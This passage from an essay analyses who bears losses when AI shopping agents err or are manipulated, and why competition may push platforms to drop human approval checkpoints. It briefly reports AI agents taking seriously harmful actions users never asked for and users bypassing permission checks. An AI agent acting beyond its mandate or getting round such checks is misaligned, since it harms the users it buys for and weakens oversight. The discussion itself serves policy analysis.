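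Major US banks are telling customers that they must bear the loss if an agent makes a mistake or is hacked, according to Collins's *Major US banks crack down on AI agent use by customers* (2026). Regulators are examining whether such policies are unfair, according to PYMNTS's *Regulators Take Closer Look at Banks’ Agentic AI Policies* (2026). American Express, by contrast, has promised to cover errors involving AI agents that use its tools, as American Banker's *Amex tries to 'grease the skids' for agentic commerce* reports.

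The UK gives deceived buyers more protection. For most credit card purchases costing more than £100 and up to £30,000, the card issuer shares liability if the seller misdescribed the goods or broke the contract. Since October 2024, banks have also had to refund most victims of fraud by bank transfer, up to £85,000 per claim, with the sending and receiving firms each paying half. The sending firm may deduct up to £100. The transfer rules exclude ordinary disputes with a genuine seller. They describe a fraudster who deceives a consumer, so a bank could argue that they don't apply when the fraudster deceived only the consumer's software.

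Current EU law limits a customer's liability for most unauthorised payments to €50, but gives no general right to a refund when a customer is tricked into authorising a payment. The pending Payment Services Regulation would add refunds for people deceived by a fraudster posing as their bank. That change would do little for the buyer of the trainers, because a fake shoe shop doesn't pose as a bank.

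Card networks' dispute rules fill some of the gaps, because a buyer can usually reverse a card payment for goods that never arrived or didn't match their description. The next table shows who would probably pay if a consumer's agent went wrong.

| What happened | Who probably pays | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| A thief stole the agent's signing key and paid by card | The bank or the seller | Proving that the agent didn't make the payment |
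| The agent paid a fake shop by card and nothing arrived | The fake shop's payment processor | The user must dispute the payment in time |
| The agent paid a fake shop by bank transfer | The user in the US, possibly the banks in the UK | The user's own agent made the payment |
| The concert seats were worse than described | The seller | Showing what the seller promised |
| The agent paid $26 too much for the right shoes | The user | There is nothing to dispute |

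The middle column doesn't list the platform, although the platform chose the threshold. The platform may lose a customer or choose to refund one, but its s is close to zero for most of these losses unless it is also the seller or the bank.

Network penalties also fall mainly on sellers and their banks. Visa's monitoring programme divides a merchant's total fraud reports and disputes by its number of online payments. In the US, Canada and Europe, the 2026 limit is 1.5% and applies only to merchants with at least 1,500 such cases a month. At about $8 a case, a merchant with 100,000 payments and 1,500 cases would owe roughly $12,000. The penalty gives merchants a reason to turn away risky agents, but the platform that sent the agents pays none of it.

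Firms that buy for themselves get less legal protection than consumers, so they bear more of the loss and have a stronger reason to set the threshold well. But the department that sets the threshold may not be the one that bears the loss, for example if the sales department sets it and the finance department absorbs the fraud losses.

### What six banks want changed

On 22 September 2026, NatWest, Bank of America, ING, Capital One, New Zealand's ASB Bank and Commonwealth Bank of Australia published principles for purchases by AI agents. The Express Tribune's *Int'l banks warn AI shopping bots raise scam, fraud and data-privacy risks* (2026) reports that the banks warned the technology was advancing faster than industry standards and consumer protections. They also said customers were keen on the idea but unsure whether they would be protected or whom to contact if something went wrong.

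An agent may shift losses onto its user by steering them towards a payment method with weaker protection. If it pays a fake shop $200 for trainers by bank transfer instead of credit card, the user may bear the loss, and the approval screen may look no different. The platform might save a card fee this way. A user can prevent the switch by naming the payment method in the mandate.

The banks proposed that companies disclose when an agent takes part in a transaction, explain more about how agents make decisions, and protect customers' data. They also want consumers and merchants to be free to choose between services that work with each other. None of these proposals settles who pays for losses. The banks also have a commercial interest here, since weaker payment methods often compete with their cards. Pizzolato (2026), in *Are banks falling behind on agentic commerce standards?*, notes that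 other payment companies were already moving ahead.

### What payment records can settle

The six banks also want a record that runs from the customer's instruction to the payment's outcome and shows what authority the customer gave the agent, according to PYMNTS's *Banks Call for Audit Trail From AI Shopping Instructions to Payment Outcome* (2026). Currently, a bank may see what an agent spent but not what the shopper allowed. A conference panel discussed this gap, as reported in PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026).

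Fortune's *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money* (2026) gives the example of an agent that orders a shirt after its user asked it to find one for less than $30 but not to buy it. The shop's records show an order from the user's account, the agent provider's show the instruction not to buy, and the payment service's show the charge. All three are accurate, but nothing connects the charge to the task. The shop accepted the order because the user had given the agent general access to the account weeks earlier.

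AP2's signed mandates close part of this gap. A shop that requires a mandate would find none for the shirt. For the trainers, the mandates would show what the user allowed and which agent's key signed the purchase. If the seller sent a counterfeit, the record of what the seller agreed to supply would help the user.

The same record could hurt the user who asked for seats "near the main stage". It would prove that the user authorised the agent to spend up to $1,000, but not whether the seats met the condition or whether the seller's text misled the agent. Precise conditions therefore protect users, because software can check them before payment and a bank can check them in a dispute.

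Law and technical standards have not yet caught up with purchases made by AI agents. The AI AGENT Act, which Senator Mark Warner introduced in July 2026, would generally require agents acting for users to keep real-time records of their actions, but Fortune notes that it doesn't expressly require a chain of evidence across different companies' systems. In September, EMVCo, the card industry's technical body, released a draft framework for agents' card payments, focusing on cases where the user's intent has to last over time, and asked for comments by the end of the month (EMVCo, 2026). Even a perfect record would establish only what happened, not who should pay for an authorised agent's honest mistake. *Agentic commerce and the battleground for new payments infrastructure* (2026), a post on the Bank of England staff blog Bank Underground, raises the question of how payment law's fixed requirements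 can work with software that doesn't always act the same way.

### Why two platforms may both drop the checkpoint

Suppose two platforms ask users to approve every purchase above $50, and each earns $10 million a year in profit. If one drops the approval requirement, its agents become faster and some of the rival's users switch to it. Its annual profit rises to $14 million and the rival's falls to $6 million. If both drop the requirement, neither gains users from the other, and disputes and complaints cut each platform's annual profit to $8 million.

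| Platform's choice | Rival keeps the checkpoint | Rival drops it |
|---|---|---|
| Keep | 10 | 6 |
| Drop | 14 | 8 |
| Drop, with a liability cost of 5 | 9 | 3 |

If its rival keeps the checkpoint, a platform earns 14 by dropping its own and 10 by keeping it. If the rival drops the checkpoint, the platform earns 8 by dropping its own and 6 by keeping it. Both platforms therefore drop it and earn 8 each, although each would earn 10 if both kept it. This is a prisoner's dilemma. A liability cost of 5 for any platform without a checkpoint reverses the result. Dropping the checkpoint then earns only 9 if the rival keeps its own and 3 if it doesn't, so keeping it is better in both cases.

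A smaller cost may lead only one of the two platforms to keep the checkpoint. With a cost of 3, a platform would drop the checkpoint if its rival kept it (11 against 10) but keep it if its rival dropped it (6 against 5). The cost has to exceed 4 for both platforms to keep the checkpoint, and a cost below 2 would not change either platform's choice.

Platforms that expect to compete for years might also keep the checkpoint without any new rule. Suppose each expects the other to drop it for good if it does so first. A platform then earns 10 every year by keeping the checkpoint, or 14 for one year and 8 every year after by dropping it. Keeping it is at least as good if the platform values next year's profit at two-thirds or more of this year's. This restraint breaks down if a rival can quietly weaken its checks or if a new company enters with no checkpoint and nothing to lose.

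The profits in the table don't measure whether users are better off. If the risk of manipulation is 1%, reviewing the trainers costs more than it saves, so competition would remove a review that users shouldn't want. Competition does harm only when it pushes the threshold beyond the level that would suit the people who bear the losses.

### Whether users see the losses and switch

The game depends on two premises. Users must notice speed but not losses, and they must be able to switch easily.

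The first premise is probably true. Someone who buys 50 things a year through an agent sees up to 50 approval requests a year. If 0.29% of purchases are manipulated, that person has about one manipulated purchase every seven years, and may not notice it. At 0.93%, they have one about every two years. Having a good chance of telling platforms with these two rates apart requires checking about 2,300 purchases on each. A platform could collect that many in an hour, while this user would need 46 years per platform.

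Easy switching is less certain. AP2's principles include an open market in which "any compliant agent can securely transact with any compliant merchant", so a user could change agents without changing shops. The six banks' call for services that work together would also make switching easier. But in the game, easier switching increases the reward for dropping the checkpoint. It therefore needs to come with better information about losses, or it may speed up the race.

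Saved cards, purchase histories and habit discourage users from switching providers. Competition may still weaken human review, because companies may try harder to win new users whom they expect to keep. A commentator quoted in American Banker's *Is the agentic payments wave leaving banks behind?* warned banks that "the one who enrolls is the one who controls".

Enough people must also want an agent that doesn't ask. Mastercard's *The race for intent, consent &amp; control* reports that only one in ten consumers are willing to let an agent complete a purchase autonomously. If that tenth of the rival's users moved and all users were equally profitable, dropping the checkpoint would shift a profit of 1 instead of 4. The platform that dropped it would earn 11 and its rival 9. The rival would earn only 8 by following, so at most one platform would drop the checkpoint. A platform could also offer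 autonomous buying as an option and leave everyone else's approvals in place.

Surveys may understate what people will accept once they have used an agent for a while. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version of Anthropic's coding tool had written rules that let some commands run without a prompt, and the share was growing by about one percentage point a week. Anthropic also reports that 62% of users had bypassed permission checks or told the tool to stop asking about commands. Programmers aren't typical shoppers, but their behavior shows that people can tire of prompts before any company removes them.

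### How competition lowered lending standards

Banks face a similar problem when they lend. A bank that examines borrowers carefully avoids bad loans, but it is slower and turns away people whom a rival might accept.

In *Bank Competition and Credit Standards* (2004), Martin Ruckes models banks that can pay to examine a borrower before making an offer. An examination is worth little when nearly all borrowers are good or nearly all are bad, much as reviewing a purchase is worthwhile only between two cut-offs. Banks therefore examine less in a boom, price competition intensifies, and weaker borrowers get loans. When the outlook worsens, competition eases and standards tighten sharply. Platforms face the equivalent danger in a year with few manipulated purchases on record, because every platform then sees less value in review and more value in speed.

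Giovanni Dell'Ariccia and Robert Marquez describe another mechanism in *Lending Booms and Lending Standards* (2006). A bank can't tell whether an unfamiliar applicant is new to borrowing or has already been turned down by another bank. When rejected borrowers are a large share of applicants, the bank protects itself by demanding collateral, which weak borrowers are reluctant to risk. When many new borrowers enter the market, that share shrinks, and banks stop requiring collateral in order to win customers. Lending grows, loan quality falls, and a banking crisis becomes more likely.

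Sellers could have the same effect on shopping platforms. Suppose a platform receives 1,000 offers, 60 of them from dishonest sellers that a rival has already refused. The risk is 6%, so reviewing the trainers is worthwhile. If 2,000 new offers arrive, all honest for simplicity, the risk falls to 2% and the platform stops reviewing, which lets the 60 dishonest offers through.

Evidence from US mortgages before the 2008 crisis fits this account. Dell'Ariccia, Deniz Igan and Luc Laeven found in *Credit Booms and Lending Standards* (2012) that lenders' refusal rates fell more where lending was growing faster, and that established lenders refused fewer applicants after large new competitors arrived.

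Mortgages also provide evidence on whether lenders are less careful when others bear the loss. A lender that sells a loan to investors passes on much of the loss if the borrower defaults, and loans to borrowers with credit scores just above 620 were easier to sell than those just below. In *Did Securitization Lead to Lax Screening?* (2010), Benjamin Keys, Tanmoy Mukherjee, Amit Seru and Vikrant Vig estimated that the easier-to-sell loans defaulted about 10% to 25% more often than similar loans that were harder to sell. Ryan Bubb and Alex Kaufman later objected that lenders used 620 as a screening cut-off for their own reasons, which could produce the gap even if selling loans had no effect. The study therefore suggests, but doesn't prove, that passing on losses made lenders careless.

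Lenders in the two models bear their own losses and still lower their standards, so making platforms liable for losses may slow their race to reduce checks without stopping it. But Dell'Ariccia and Marquez also find that the total gain from lending is greater when standards are lower, because more good borrowers get loans. Fewer checks on agents could likewise benefit buyers as a group while making a month of heavy losses more likely.

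### Where the market is moving

Some companies have begun to remove approval steps or plan to. In April 2026, Stripe launched a wallet for agents that releases a payment credential only after the user approves the particular purchase. Stripe says it plans to let users cap their agents' spending and decide which purchases no longer need approval, according to the announcement quoted in sysdesign-wiki's *Per-transaction human approval for agent spend*. American Express describes a similar control that lets a customer tell an agent to buy a product if it costs less than $300.

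Anthropic's change was the largest, although it concerns actions in general, not purchases specifically. From 14 August 2026, new sessions of its coding tool on most individual and team plans used automatic checks by default instead of asking the user to approve each action. In October, the company announced the same default for most Claude apps on those plans. Users who had already chosen a different default kept it, and large organisations could at first decide for themselves.

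Other evidence supports keeping the checkpoint. Visa found in May 2026 that 23% of US consumers trusted generative AI to handle payments, but 61% did when Visa secured the transaction. Visa sells that security, so the second figure partly promotes its own product, but it also suggests that people care about who backs the agent. According to Consumer Reports' *The Consumer Finance AI Standard*, only 15% of people were comfortable with an agent applying for credit on their behalf.

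Banks have their own reasons for caution. Mastercard reports that most financial institutions expect fraud to increase significantly as agents buy more. Commonwealth Bank warns in *Our approach to adopting AI* (2025) that it may not be responsible for outside agents its customers use. According to Visa, European banks including Barclays, ING and HSBC UK have completed live purchases by agents, but with passkeys to support the usual authentication. Card rules add to this caution, because a seller that authenticates a cardholder can usually pass the cost of stolen-card fraud to the issuer. Sellers may therefore keep asking for confirmation after platforms have stopped.

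What agents buy will also affect how soon thresholds rise. Payments Dive reports a prediction that for the next 12 to 18 months agents will mostly make repeat and low-value purchases, often from large retailers. Review is least useful for these purchases, so platforms could raise thresholds on them without doing much harm. But platforms might keep a threshold chosen for purchases like phone cables when agents start to buy from unfamiliar sellers.

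### Competitive pressure or better software

A platform may remove a checkpoint because of pressure from competitors or because it has found something that works better. The outcome for users can be very different, but the platform will probably cite convenience in its announcement in either case.

Software has a large advantage because it answers at once. At a 5% risk, the weaker reviewer catches 45% of manipulated purchases, but the wait and the reviewer's time reduce the benefit. A free, instant program that wrongly refused the same share of sound purchases would do as well on average if it caught only 34%. A platform can therefore have good reason to replace people with software that misses slightly more manipulated purchases.

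Anthropic's change seems to reflect mostly better software. In the study described earlier, the classifier stopped far more dangerous commands than people did. The company also examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Among those with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% in automatic mode. This comparison is weaker evidence than the controlled study because users chose their own mode and may have done riskier work in one than in the other, and because a model did the grading.

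The tool also goes back to asking the user after three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, and Anthropic still recommends that people personally review high-stakes changes to live systems. A company that only wanted to reduce interruptions would have less reason to do either.

Anthropic also had commercial motives. It advertises that business users of automatic mode complete about 25% more code submissions, and it stopped charging for the automatic checks on the affected plans. The payroll company Gusto adopted the mode because tired engineers were starting to bypass permission checks altogether, so the realistic alternative to checks by software there was no checks.

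This doesn't establish that software can replace human approval of purchases, because a seller's false description is harder to spot than a dangerous command. A platform that stops asking users to approve purchases should therefore be able to show, on the same set of test purchases, how many manipulated ones its software catches, how many sound ones it refuses, and how people do on both. If it can show only that users complete more purchases, competition is the more likely reason it stopped asking.

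### Remedies and their costs

The most direct remedy is to make platforms pay part of the loss when they choose not to ask for human review. In the commission example, a share of about 19% was enough to align the platform's threshold with the buyer's. A law could hardly set a separate share for every commission and product, but a moderate one would do better than nothing or the full amount.

The main objection is that users who get their money back check less. In the earlier model of a reviewer's effort, a shopper with $200 at stake and a 5% risk caught 95% of manipulated purchases. If a refund covered all but $50, the same shopper would catch 80%. With $10 at stake, the shopper wouldn't check at all. Refunds also encourage false claims. If the platform instead pays a penalty to a regulator, users still have a reason to check and nothing to gain from a false claim, but victims don't get their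 money back.

Publishing loss rates could let users see the losses, which the argument so far assumes they can't. If enough users then left a careless platform, dropping the checkpoint could bring in less than the 10 it earned before, and the race would end without any liability. But a platform that looks harder for losses finds more of them. Suppose manipulation affects 0.93% of purchases on one platform, which detects a fifth of the cases, and 0.29% on another, which detects nine in ten. The first would publish a rate of 0.19% and the second 0.26%, so the safer platform would look worse. An outside body could avoid this by running the same test purchases through every platform. It would have to change the tests often, or platforms would learn to pass them without getting safer.

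Common minimum standards stop platforms from gaining an advantage by dropping below the minimum. They could require, for example, that an agent ask for approval before its first payment to an unknown seller. But standards are slow to change and can protect the wrong checkpoint. A 2025 rule requiring a person to approve every risky command would have blocked the switch to a classifier that caught more of them. A standard is safer if it sets a required catch rate and lets the platform choose whether people or software do the checking. Large companies may also write standards that small rivals can't afford to meet, and competitors who agree to keep purchases slow could break competition law, so a regulator or an open standards body is better placed to set the minimum.

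Insurers can charge platforms more for careless thresholds. For purchases like the trainers with a 5% risk, the expected loss is $10 without review and about $5.20 with the weaker reviewer. An insurer that can tell whether a platform reviews these purchases can offer a $4.80 discount for doing so, the same amount review would save a platform that bore the whole loss. If the insurer can't tell, the discount disappears, along with the incentive to review. Insurers also risk many claims at once when the firms they cover use the same model. Suppose an insurer covers 50 firms like the one in the earlier example, each with average losses of $580 a month. A single trick that worked on a tenth of their purchases would cost $1 million in one month, almost three years of expected losses.

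A platform can also offer its own guarantee, as American Express has done. This helps users who can't judge the risk, because a promise to repay losses costs a careless platform more than a safe one. On a $200 purchase, full cover costs 58 cents if the risk is 0.29% and $10 if it is 5%. The terms matter, because a guarantee against the agent's errors might not cover a seller's lies and is unlikely to cover the $26 overpayment that nobody notices.
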